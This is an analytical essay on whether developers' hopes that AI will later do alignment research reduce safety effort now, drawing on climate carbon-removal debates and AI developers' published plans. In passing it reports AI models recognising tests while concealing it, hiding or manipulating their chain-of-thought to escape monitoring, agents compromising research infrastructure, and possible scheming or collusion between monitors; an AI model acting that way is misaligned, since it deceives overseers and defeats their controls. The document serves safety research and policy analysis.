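# Does expecting AI to solve alignment later weaken safety effort today?

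## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Several AI developers expect future AI systems to do much of this work. If that expectation leads developers to do less today, and the future systems then do less than expected, the work will not be done when it is needed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith favours automating the research but lists this kind of complacency among the practical worries about it. Climate researchers have argued for more than twenty years about a similar worry, that the prospect of taking carbon out of the air later weakens the will to cut emissions now.

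*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that received comments from more than a hundred participants from 13 countries, defines alignment in much the same way and adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour. A typical task is to make a model less deceptive. Under pressure, a model may assert something that contradicts its own knowledge. A researcher devises a training method that might discourage this, retrains the model, and measures whether it deceives less often without getting worse at mathematics or following instructions.

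Oversight means the methods people use, often with AI's help, to check what a system does and correct it. Code review is an everyday example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check, so their employer, OpenAI, also has an AI reviewer examine it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said the aim was for people's ability to verify code to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

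Interpretability research explains a system's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into readable text. One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Researchers applied this method to a safety test in which the model could take destructive actions while coding. 16% of the time, the explanations contained signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this. The explanations can be wrong, so Anthropic's researchers look for other evidence before relying on one.

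Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems do with little or no human work on each step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the deception task just described and nine others. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour and submits it for scoring, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. People chose the failures and the tests. Anthropic, where part of the team works, says the motive for such experiments is that AI is beginning to build itself and safety research has to keep pace.

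### How a promised removal delays a cut

An emission cut keeps greenhouse gas out of the air, as when a utility closes a coal-fired power station. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide back out of the air and stores it, for example by growing new forests or using machines. Solar geoengineering leaves the gas in the air and cools the Earth by reflecting a small part of the sunlight back into space. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, write that solar geoengineering "merely masks" the problem of excess carbon.

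Suppose a government has a fixed carbon budget through 2100 and plans to close a coal station in 2030 to stay within it. Engineers then report that machines could remove the station's post-2030 emissions from the air in the 2060s for less than the closure would cost. The budget still balances on paper, so the government keeps the station open. Little is lost if the machines work as planned, but if they prove too expensive or the stored carbon leaks, it will be too late to prevent the emissions. *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) defines mitigation deterrence as the prospect of reduced or delayed emission cuts that results from introducing, or merely considering, another climate intervention. By this definition, deterrence can occur before any removal machine exists.

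McLaren also shows how a promise of future carbon removal can lead people to put off more emissions cuts than the removal would make up for. In the example, volunteers plant trees that should capture 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and perhaps a company that buys credits for the trees each take this as a licence to emit 100 tonnes. Each of them reasons sensibly enough, but together they may emit 400 tonnes, while the trees capture 100 tonnes only if they survive.

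In the comparison with AI, safety work left undone this year corresponds to an emission cut not made, and automated alignment research corresponds to carbon removal. The comparison is loose in at least one respect, because a tonne removed can cancel a tonne emitted, but safety work has no such unit. AI might later do some of the safety work in people's place, but people will need to have done some of it themselves to judge whether the AI's work is any good.

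### The causal claim

The claim at issue is that present safety effort is lower than it would have been had nobody expected AI to do the work later. Safety effort here means the people, computing power and money that a developer or funder gives to alignment, oversight and interpretability. Write E₁ for the effort a developer makes today, and E₀ for the effort it would have made without anyone's expecting that later help. Crowding out is then the difference:

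crowding out = E₀ − E₁

A negative result would mean that the expectation has raised effort, which economists call crowding in.

E₀ needs care because people who expect AI to do safety work usually hold related beliefs too. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. People who expect AI to help with alignment therefore tend to expect dangerous AI as well, which gives them more reason than most to spend on safety now. A comparison between believers and sceptics could easily show believers spending more, even if the expectation of help had reduced their spending. The right comparison holds the forecast of AI's power, the rivals and the budget fixed, and removes only the belief that AI will do the safety work.

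Crowding out in this sense may be reasonable. E* is the level of effort that the real prospects of later help would justify. If a developer would have employed 100 safety researchers without expecting later help, E* is 85, and it employs 60, then crowding out is 40, of which 15 is justified and 25 is excess. "Real prospects" means what a careful person could have known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. This includes the delivery risk, which is the chance that the later work does not come, comes too late or cannot be trusted.

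### Four causes of the same shortfall

An invented laboratory, Northgate, has 60 safety researchers. A visitor who thinks it should have 100 would see the same shortfall of 40 in each of the following cases.

In the first, the postponement is justified. Northgate had planned to hire 40 people to read old transcripts for signs of deception. It decides to wait because its tests indicate that next year's model will do the reading as well and far more cheaply, and it will release nothing in the meantime that depends on the results. Carlsmith describes the opposite mistake, which he calls premature effort, as spending scarce time on work that would have gone much faster one step of AI progress later. Ordinary substitution is common in climate policy too. A contribution to *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that investing in solar panels reduces the emissions saved by investing in energy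 efficiency, and vice versa. Reynolds, in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, goes further and argues that cutting emissions less in response to climate engineering could, on balance, benefit people and the environment.

In a case of excess crowding out, Northgate's directors see an AI agent do well on a few tasks with clear scores, conclude that agents will soon handle all of alignment, and close a 40-person interpretability group. A fair reading of the same results would have supported closing only 15 posts. The directors' mistake is to treat success on clearly scored tasks as evidence about other kinds of task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear criterion of success, and that human judgement on these tasks is systematically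 flawed.

A third possibility is that the promise is made in bad faith. Northgate's directors never believed that AI would do the safety work. They settled on 60 researchers because they wanted the money for products, and when a minister proposes a rule that would force them to employ 100, they tell her that automated researchers are on the way. Carlsmith calls this worry "cover". The promise didn't affect the directors' own choice, but if the minister believes it and drops the rule, Northgate employs 40 fewer safety researchers than it would have if nobody had expected AI to do the work. If she sees through it, the promise changes nothing. *Beyond “Net-Zero”* describes a loose parallel in climate policy. At a United Nations meeting in March 2019, the American and Saudi delegations objected to a text saying that geoengineering should not replace faster emission cuts, and suggested that carbon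 removal would allow the continued use of fossil fuels. They may have been sincere, so this is evidence of a convenient promise more than of a dishonest one.

Competition alone can produce the same number. Nobody at Northgate expects AI to ever do alignment research, but a rival is three months ahead, so Northgate moves 40 people from safety to its next product. Here E₀ and E₁ are both 60, and debunking automated alignment would not restore any of those 40 safety posts.

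Real laboratories will mix these four causes, and there are others. One is the belief that alignment is easier than it looked. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. His departure lowers safety effort, but his reasons don't rely on AI doing alignment research later.

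### Total, share and make-up

"Safety effort has fallen" can mean at least three things: that the total fell, that safety's share of research fell, or that a particular kind of safety work shrank. Suppose Northgate, a hypothetical AI company, had 60 safety researchers among 400 research staff last year and has 90 among 900 this year. The total rose by half while the share dropped from 15% to 10%. Suppose also that its interpretability group shrank from 30 people to 10 while a project to automate alignment research grew from 5 to 55. Northgate could truthfully say that its safety staff grew, even though safety's share of research staff fell and interpretability lost two-thirds of its people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work. This is a claim about relative effort, and it leaves open whether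 the total is rising.

Automation also makes spending a less reliable measure of how much work is done. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their AI researchers at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, a laboratory that replaced 1,000 human hours with 10,000 AI hours would cut its spending on researchers from $150,000 to $40,000, not counting the processors on which the agents train their models. Effort measured in money would fall, but the amount of work done could rise substantially, though an hour of AI work is hardly equivalent to an hour of human work.

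The make-up of safety effort is the hardest of the three to judge, because even a well-run programme would change it. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing the evaluations that measure success. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which people set the targets and assemble the evidence that a system is safe, and a later one in which people act more like a body that funds research and assesses the results. A programme following that path could move staff out of routine experiments, but it would keep the groups that can tell good automated research from bad, since their work becomes more valuable as automated research grows.

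### The dispute over "moral hazard"

Climate writers often call all of this moral hazard. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance, and Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote a complaint from 1885 that it was already "rather a jumble of ideas". Economists later narrowed it to the risk that arises when insurance leads the insured to change their behaviour in ways the insurer does not detect. The standard example is an owner who skips an expensive fire-protection system because the building is insured, even if he has no intention of burning it down. Tsipiras and Grant (2022), in *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard*, stress the central condition that the insured no longer bear the full consequences of the risks they take.

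Northgate has no such policy. If it postpones safety work and the later work fails, its own staff and owners may suffer along with everyone else. Wagner and Zizzamia make this objection about the climate, where often no higher authority shields people from the consequences of their actions. Insurance also pays after a loss, whereas a developer that counts on automated alignment is predicting that the loss won't happen. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, call "moral hazard" a misnomer and suggest "lack of self-control" or "risk compensation" instead. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels safer.

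The older term, "moral hazard", partly fits. Most of the people whom a failure would harm do not work at Northgate and cannot see how carefully it tests its models. Harm to outsiders and hidden conduct also matter in insurance. But no one has agreed to pay for the loss, as an insurer would, so the analogy gives little guidance on what to do. "Crowding out" is the safer phrase because it implies nothing about who bears the harm.

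Jebari and colleagues also have a larger objection that changing the name would not resolve. They argue that the climate now requires both emission cuts and carbon removal, that governments can adopt policies to prevent one from displacing the other, and that constant talk of substitution makes it more likely. They would rather compare whole packages of policies, an approach they call risk-response feedback. This is sensible advice for governments, and a developer could likewise fund automation while protecting its interpretability budget, but the argument does not show that developers are doing so. In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, Lin keeps the old term and draws on psychology and studies of risk compensation to conclude that geoengineering would likely undermine other climate efforts.

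### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe a world in which no one expects AI to do safety work, so all evidence about E₀ is indirect. McLaren describes the counterfactuals in the climate case as "riddled with uncertainties".

In published plans, developers say what they expect, but the plans don't show what they would have spent on safety without that expectation, and it is hard to tell whether a plan is sincere. Mathematical models of incentives can show when a developer would gain by waiting and when competition would make it wait too long, but only for developers that resemble the one in the model. Climate scenarios allow a cleaner comparison because a modeller can run the same scenario with and without carbon removal and compare the emission cuts, but this only shows how a cost-minimising calculation behaves. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Carbon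 Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* that researchers commonly recognise that carbon removal deters emission cuts in such modelled pathways. Researchers who study individuals and those who study political and economic structures disagree about whether this happens in the real world.

Experiments on the public can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who hears about the remedy, but they usually measure trivial outcomes. Merk and Wagner reached about 340,000 Facebook users and counted page likes and newsletter sign-ups, which they admit are small actions. These are very different from a research director's decisions about a budget. The record of companies and governments does show real decisions about money, but many causes act on them at once and are hard to separate.

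Tests of automated alignment research are evidence about E*, the level of effort that would be justified. They can suggest whether postponing work is wise, but not whether anyone has postponed it. Spending data can show that a total, a share or a particular team has shrunk, but a shrinking share fits all four versions of Northgate. The best evidence for telling those versions apart would be internal budget papers that give future automation as the reason for dropping a project, preferably written before anyone outside had asked. Failing that, a sudden change in expectations, such as one caused by a surprising test result, would help if the laboratories that believed the result then cut their safety teams and equally hard-pressed rivals that doubted it did not.

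## What AI developers say future AI will do for safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, keep their budget papers private, but each has published plans for how AI might help make later AI safe. The plans differ in how much of the work they leave to AI, and OpenAI's has changed a good deal since 2023.

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would have four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no method for this, because its existing methods relied on human supervision and people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The team would instead build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder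 Ilya Sutskever, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that they would then ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

This left the hardest problem to an AI system that did not yet exist, but people still had a lot of work to do first. The team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, and study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internals. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods detected the worst of them.

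Nearly all of that is oversight and interpretability, the work that one might expect a promise of automation to displace. OpenAI was hiring people to do it, and said the new team was in addition to its existing safety work. Planning to use an automated researcher made research on how to check it more valuable, so economists would call the two complements. At least on paper, the 2023 plan appears to add to current safety work more than it displaces it.

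OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, to be used over four years. The pledge did not cover anything it bought afterwards, so if its supply had then grown tenfold, the full pledge would have equalled 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI addressed the possibility of failure. It said that solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence. If it did not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let the company and the research community "plan appropriately". OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to stop building more capable systems.

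### What OpenAI now expects, and when

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, with alignment research as one of its uses. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman set targets of September 2026 for an "automated AI research intern" and March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher." "We may totally fail at this goal," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

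The dates have not changed, but descriptions of the system due in 2028 have. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the original goal was a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. By June 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by 2028, alongside its own researchers (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept March 2028 as the date for the researcher, and said that this system should also work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) described the same goal as a system that could set its own research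 questions with less supervision. OpenAI could therefore say it had met the 2028 goal with systems that differ considerably in how independently they work.

The timetable has also slipped, though the new dates obscure this. OpenAI's 2023 plan was for the team to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027 with help from an automated researcher. OpenAI now expects an automated researcher about eight months after that. The two systems are not quite the same, but anyone who postponed safety work in 2023 because of the original schedule would have been relying on help that is running late.

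OpenAI is, if anything, more explicit than before about relying on AI to help with alignment. Altman and Pachocki write that they believe they will need AIs to iterate alongside people to make sufficient progress on alignment. Pachocki (2026) explains why in *An Alien Mind*. He sees the central difficulty as generalisation, meaning that developers cannot be sure how a model will act in situations unlike those in its training. He says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of this and that people seem unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. Until such a theory exists, he wants to test alignment methods by experiment and to slow the scaling of AI where those tests do not give enough confidence.

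### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave to AI

Anthropic's statements are more conditional. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the company tested whether language models could help to align themselves, using one research problem that it chose because it had a single objective score. It warned that success there did not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists and that human oversight "remains essential". In August, Anthropic wrote that once its model Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors".

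Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from 2026, gives the fullest account and describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results, which is where Anthropic thinks things are heading. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and people mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic says it is least certain how alignment would go in this third future. The models might find solutions that people have not reached. They might also pass on small faults that become more frequent and harder to understand with each successor, until people lose control. Anthropic is much less confident here than a developer planning to have AI solve alignment would be, though in this future AI would have to solve it.

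Google DeepMind set out its approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge a model's work. The second is to put monitoring and access controls around the model, so that a misaligned one can do less harm. AI-driven alignment research comes up mainly among the background assumptions. According to Rohin Shah, a co-author, if AI greatly speeds up AI development, it could speed up safety work to match. The approach itself is therefore to be built from present research, and automation is a condition for keeping it workable if development accelerates.

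### Present work and fixed amounts

All three companies describe a good deal of current safety work. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, which can reveal an intention to cheat. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more of it without putting it into words. He hopes to supplement this method with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals.

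Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general. If he is right, a company that wants automated researchers has a commercial reason to fund oversight and interpretability before those researchers exist. It may still spend too little, but its hopes for automation would give it a reason to fund this work now as well as a reason to put it off.

OpenAI's current posts, *Built for broad benefit*, *Research acceleration* and *An Alien Mind*, do not replace the 20% pledge with a new commitment of resources. The same figure reappeared in August 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of the overhead from its new monitoring. This is evidence of real present effort, but the compute goes to ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI could do without funding any research into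 how to align models.

The figures OpenAI does publish on automation have the same gap. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human labour. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to do through building and running experiments to communicating the results. It did not sort the output by purpose, so readers cannot tell how much of the agents' work went to safety and how much to making models more capable.

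Anthropic does not set a specific share for safety in *When AI builds itself* or in its two posts on automated alignment research. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does set public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company's safety policy requires such roadmaps and distinguishes Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

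Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thinks the lack of numbers is the weakest part of all three companies' plans. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the companies make no real quantitative claims about what fraction of their AI or human labour will go to safety once AI is doing most AI research. She worries that competition will then leave very little for safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might assign 100 of them to safety, which could be more than it had before but would be only 0.1% of its labour.

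### If the help does not come

OpenAI now gives a firmer answer than it did in 2023. It says that if it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system, it will respond in ways that include slowing or stopping development or deployment. In July 2026, it did pause one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened controls, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But it was responding to a security failure that had already happened. A company may find it harder to stop because alignment research has fallen behind, since no single event would make that obvious.

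Slowing down does not by itself move resources to safety. During that summer's restrictions, most training experiments on OpenAI's new Astra models tested safety and security improvements. In August the company restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking abilities, and the processors given to Astra-class training fell by another 59.2% in a week. About 85% of what Astra lost went to other models. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally go to other uses in research.

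Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it plans to work on the verification this would need. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change which company was ahead. Google DeepMind also plans for failure, with monitoring and access controls as a second line of defence in case training produces a misaligned model.

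| Plan | Left to future AI | To be done now | Amount or share fixed | If the later work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Working out how to align superintelligence | Build, check and stress-test the automated researcher | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | Use the findings to "plan appropriately" |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Perhaps a significant fraction of all research by March 2028, alignment included | Alignment training, monitoring of reasoning, tighter research environments | None in the June and September posts | Slow or stop development or deployment |
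| Anthropic, 2026 | Possibly aligning Claude's stronger successors | Trials of automated research under human oversight; public goals in four areas | None in the three posts on AI research by AI | Slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do so |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Speeding up safety work if AI speeds up everything else | Amplified oversight, robust training, monitoring, access control | None, by Cotra's account | Monitoring and access control limit the harm |

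### Hiring or handing over

Critics often say that every company plans to have AI do its alignment homework. Cotra says, more mildly, that all three companies' stated plans give AI a growing part in safety as it improves, and that some are more explicit than others about a decisive period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research. She does not mean this as an accusation, and she is fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to help control and align the next, provided that people notice the decisive period coming and that it lasts at least six months or so. The approach fails if AI leaps to superintelligence within weeks, or if the AI of the time is good only at improving AI.

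Shah rejects the homework description for Google DeepMind. He sees AI-driven research as much like hiring, because there is a lot of work to do and more hands get more of it done. He would like recruits to be as competent as possible, even more competent than he is. Some may be disruptive, and some may produce work that looks good only because their manager is bad at judging it. Shah accepts that AI makes these risks worse, but he doesn't think this changes the basic picture, or that anyone would describe a manager's plan as hiring people and having them do the work. He also objects to the common argument that the company is really relying on automation because none of the paper's other methods will work on very powerful AI. Shah doesn't share that belief about the methods and thinks several of them could go quite far.

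One reply extended the hiring analogy to ten thousand copies of a recruit who thinks fifty times faster than anyone else, with some of the copies working in the personnel department. Those copies would choose and train the next recruits, so the harm from a single bad appointment could spread through the whole organisation. Shah answered that human staff also flatter their managers, cut corners and prepare for interviews, that large organisations cope with this imperfectly, and that developers have far more ways to shape and control an AI than employers have with their staff. He agreed that the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of whether later ones will scheme, because today's are not yet capable enough.

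Other critics argued that without a roadmap that extends to superintelligence, the company will end up relying on AI by default, whatever it intends now. One feared that AI would then produce conceptual work that was convincing but wrong. Shah replied that he does not think large novel projects need that kind of plan. Speaking for himself and not the company, he described his approach as forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, working out how to address them, and repeating the process. When a critic cited the Apollo programme as a project that had a roadmap early on, Shah said that by that standard the 2025 paper was a roadmap too.

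In the most useful reply, a critic described four degrees of delegation. AI can watch for cheating, which it already does. It can design better algorithms to criteria people specify. It can make progress on a goal people cannot state precisely, such as understanding a model's internals. Or people can hand over the whole process and do only a little checking. The critic argued that a developer avoids full handover only if today's methods keep working as AI becomes more powerful, or if people can keep up as new methods are invented. Both may be true, but developers should state when their plans depend on either.

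Judging by the text of the 2025 paper, Shah is right that it doesn't hand alignment over to AI. Cotra's milder claim still holds, since AI plays a growing part in any approach that counts on it to speed up safety work. The slogan about homework fits OpenAI's 2023 plan best, though even that plan began with years of human research. How much a developer expects to delegate is a better guide than the slogan to the risk of crowding out. A developer that expects only better algorithms from AI still needs people who can write the criteria, whereas one that expects to hand everything over could persuade itself that it needs very few people.

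### What Cotra would do beforehand

Cotra expects to rely heavily on AI but still wants a good deal done first. She suggests starting with the work that AI will be least able to do later. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take years to build, however good the AI's advice is, and so does public acceptance of an idea. If governments are to consider a treaty that slows AI down and shifts much of its labour to protective work, she thinks people need to have heard of it well in advance. She would also like governments to remove the red tape that keeps them from adopting AI, so that regulators do not fall far behind the companies they regulate.

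She hopes each developer will gradually raise the share of its internal AI use that goes to safety as its systems improve, on some kind of schedule, because large companies rarely make sudden changes well. She would like developers to report honestly how they divide human labour, AI labour and training effort between safety and capabilities. She also wants to know what fraction of a company's code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed, which would show how much people have stepped back from this work. These measures would help with delivery risk, and the labour figures would do much to show whether safety effort was falling.

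Cotra's proposal for funders comes closest to moving money from the present to the future. She said that more than 80% of her foundation's grant money went on salaries, but that in a few years AI might be better at the work than most of the people it pays. She thought funders should then spend most of the money on AI labour, either through developers' paid services or by renting processors. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that this could mean having billions of dollars ready to spend very quickly. Cotra took seriously the risk that developers might keep their best models to themselves, or charge too much when everyone wants computing power. To hedge against rising prices, a funder could own shares in chip makers, or own processors and rent them out until it needs them.

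A foundation that saves a billion dollars to spend on AI labour in 2030 has a billion less to spend on researchers before then, unless it would have saved the money anyway. The proposal could therefore reduce safety effort today. It may well be justified if later labour is much cheaper and the funder can buy it. Cotra said clearly that funders should not wait for the decisive period to act, and her foundation was already paying for AI subscriptions for many of the people it supported. She also suggested that if AI became very good at mathematics, as it since has, the foundation might move its technical grants towards more mathematical work, which would change the mix of safety research without necessarily reducing the total.

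### Why the plans cannot show an effect on spending

The documents show that OpenAI believes it needs AI's help to align advanced AI, that Anthropic is preparing for the possibility of handing much of the work over to AI, and that Google DeepMind expects AI to be useful but doesn't build its approach around it. A developer could hold any of these positions and spend either more or less on safety.

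Suppose Northgate, the invented laboratory, publishes a sentence like OpenAI's about needing AIs to make enough progress on alignment. Its directors might have written it after closing the interpretability group because they expect AI to do that work better soon, or after doubling the group because they will need people who can check what the AI produces. A reader outside the company could not tell which from the sentence. Even if every plan included a fixed amount, the reader could not tell whether safety effort had risen or fallen, since a pledge of 20% could be a cut from 30% or a rise from 10%.

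Pachocki gives one example of work that OpenAI has put off and explains why. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but does not prioritize this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. None of these OpenAI or Anthropic posts gives a similar example of an interpretability or oversight project that the company has dropped because AI will do it later.

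## When leaving safety work for later is the better choice

A developer that dropped an interpretability project because it expects AI to do the work later might be right to do so, depending on what the delay saves and what happens if the help never comes. These two factors determine E*, the justified level of present effort, and therefore how much of any reduction in effort is excessive.

### What a developer gains by waiting

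Labour may be far cheaper later. At the hourly rates Chen and colleagues reported, $150 for people and about $4 for AI, a million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of AI work, excluding the cost of processors. Suppose that in two years AI agents can do interpretability research at the same price, but an hour of their work is worth a tenth of a human hour. The million would then buy 3.75 times as much work as it does now. Even with a 50% chance that the agents prove useless, the expected amount of work would be almost twice today's.

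Later researchers will also know more about the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord calls today's lack of this knowledge nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She did nothing foolish, but she would have achieved more by starting later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

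An AI safety method can become much less useful within a few years, as OpenAI is finding with its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Researchers who wait until the system they worry about exists can test it directly in a closed environment instead of guessing which findings from weaker models will carry over. If they can trust the system enough, they can also use it to work on the problem.

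### Work that cheap labour cannot hurry

Some research has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Adding workers at the end does little to shorten a long series of such stages. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of his others, because the examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. But a couple of years is a long time in AI, and a laboratory with a million hours of AI labour would still have to wait for one experiment's results before designing another that depends on them.

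*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two examples from current practice of safety work that is worth little until earlier work is done. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so researchers need ways to detect or suppress this awareness before they can rely on tests of alignment. Similarly, a developer that wants one AI to monitor another must first find out whether the two would collude.

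The same post contains a good reply to the argument from nearsightedness. It predicts that AI systems as capable as top human researchers will make almost all of today's preparation obsolete, but recommends the preparation anyway. If tests and procedures are ready on the day a new model appears, the model can immediately help make its successor safer. A procedure useful for only one year may still be worth building if that year matters enough.

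Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment as a chain. At each stage, people and many copies of one AI agent study how to align the next, more capable agent, and estimate the probability that it is scheming (hiding aims its developers would reject). The plan works only if the first agent is not scheming, and the developer has to establish that before it can safely rely on any agent's research.

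Safety work at each stage of AI development also takes time. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI progress becomes twice as fast, developers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so they get less safety research out of each generation, however cheap its labour is. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that automated alignment research helps a lot, but that a developer still needs enough time at every stage to make the next one safe.

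Other preparations are slow because they are not mainly thinking. Cotra's examples were stockpiles and public acceptance of a treaty. The Apollo post adds physical security for data centres, the habits of a company's staff, and agreement within the company to give safety experiments enough computing power when everyone else wants it too.

Fields also take years to grow. Ord thought that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord did not understand what Dafoe meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

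It is hard to use growth as an argument for direct research, however, because Ord used it in 2014 to recommend putting more of that research off. He proposed spending a decade building up people, money and influence and working out priorities, with more of the research on specific risks to follow in later decades. He made exceptions for early research that shows which risks are credible or gives a field enough academic standing to attract others. That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's own schedule it is now time for research on specific risks. The expected date of advanced AI has also hardly moved, although twelve of the years before it have passed. In a survey Ord cited at the time, the median expert estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040. His own median for AI that transforms the world, a slightly different milestone, is now 2038.

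### An uncertain deadline

AI could arrive well before the expected date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that this possibility favours early work, because only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have a chance to prepare for a late one.

Cotton-Barratt compares AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. He assumes that people have very little idea how hard the safety problem is, so the work required could differ by several orders of magnitude. Under that assumption, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one more unit falls as the total rises. He writes the value of an extra unit of present work on either problem as, in effect,

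value = p × n / r

where p is the probability of facing that problem, n is how relevant present work is to it, and r is all the work people will have done on it by the deadline.

He then collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that later AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at later AI.

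A second version assumes that work done now attracts more work, and that this growth continues until the deadline. The totals then depend on how much work has already gone into each problem, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two versions. The estimates also varied a lot. If the ratio of total work is 1.4, the lowest guess, instead of 10, the first version favours the later problem too.

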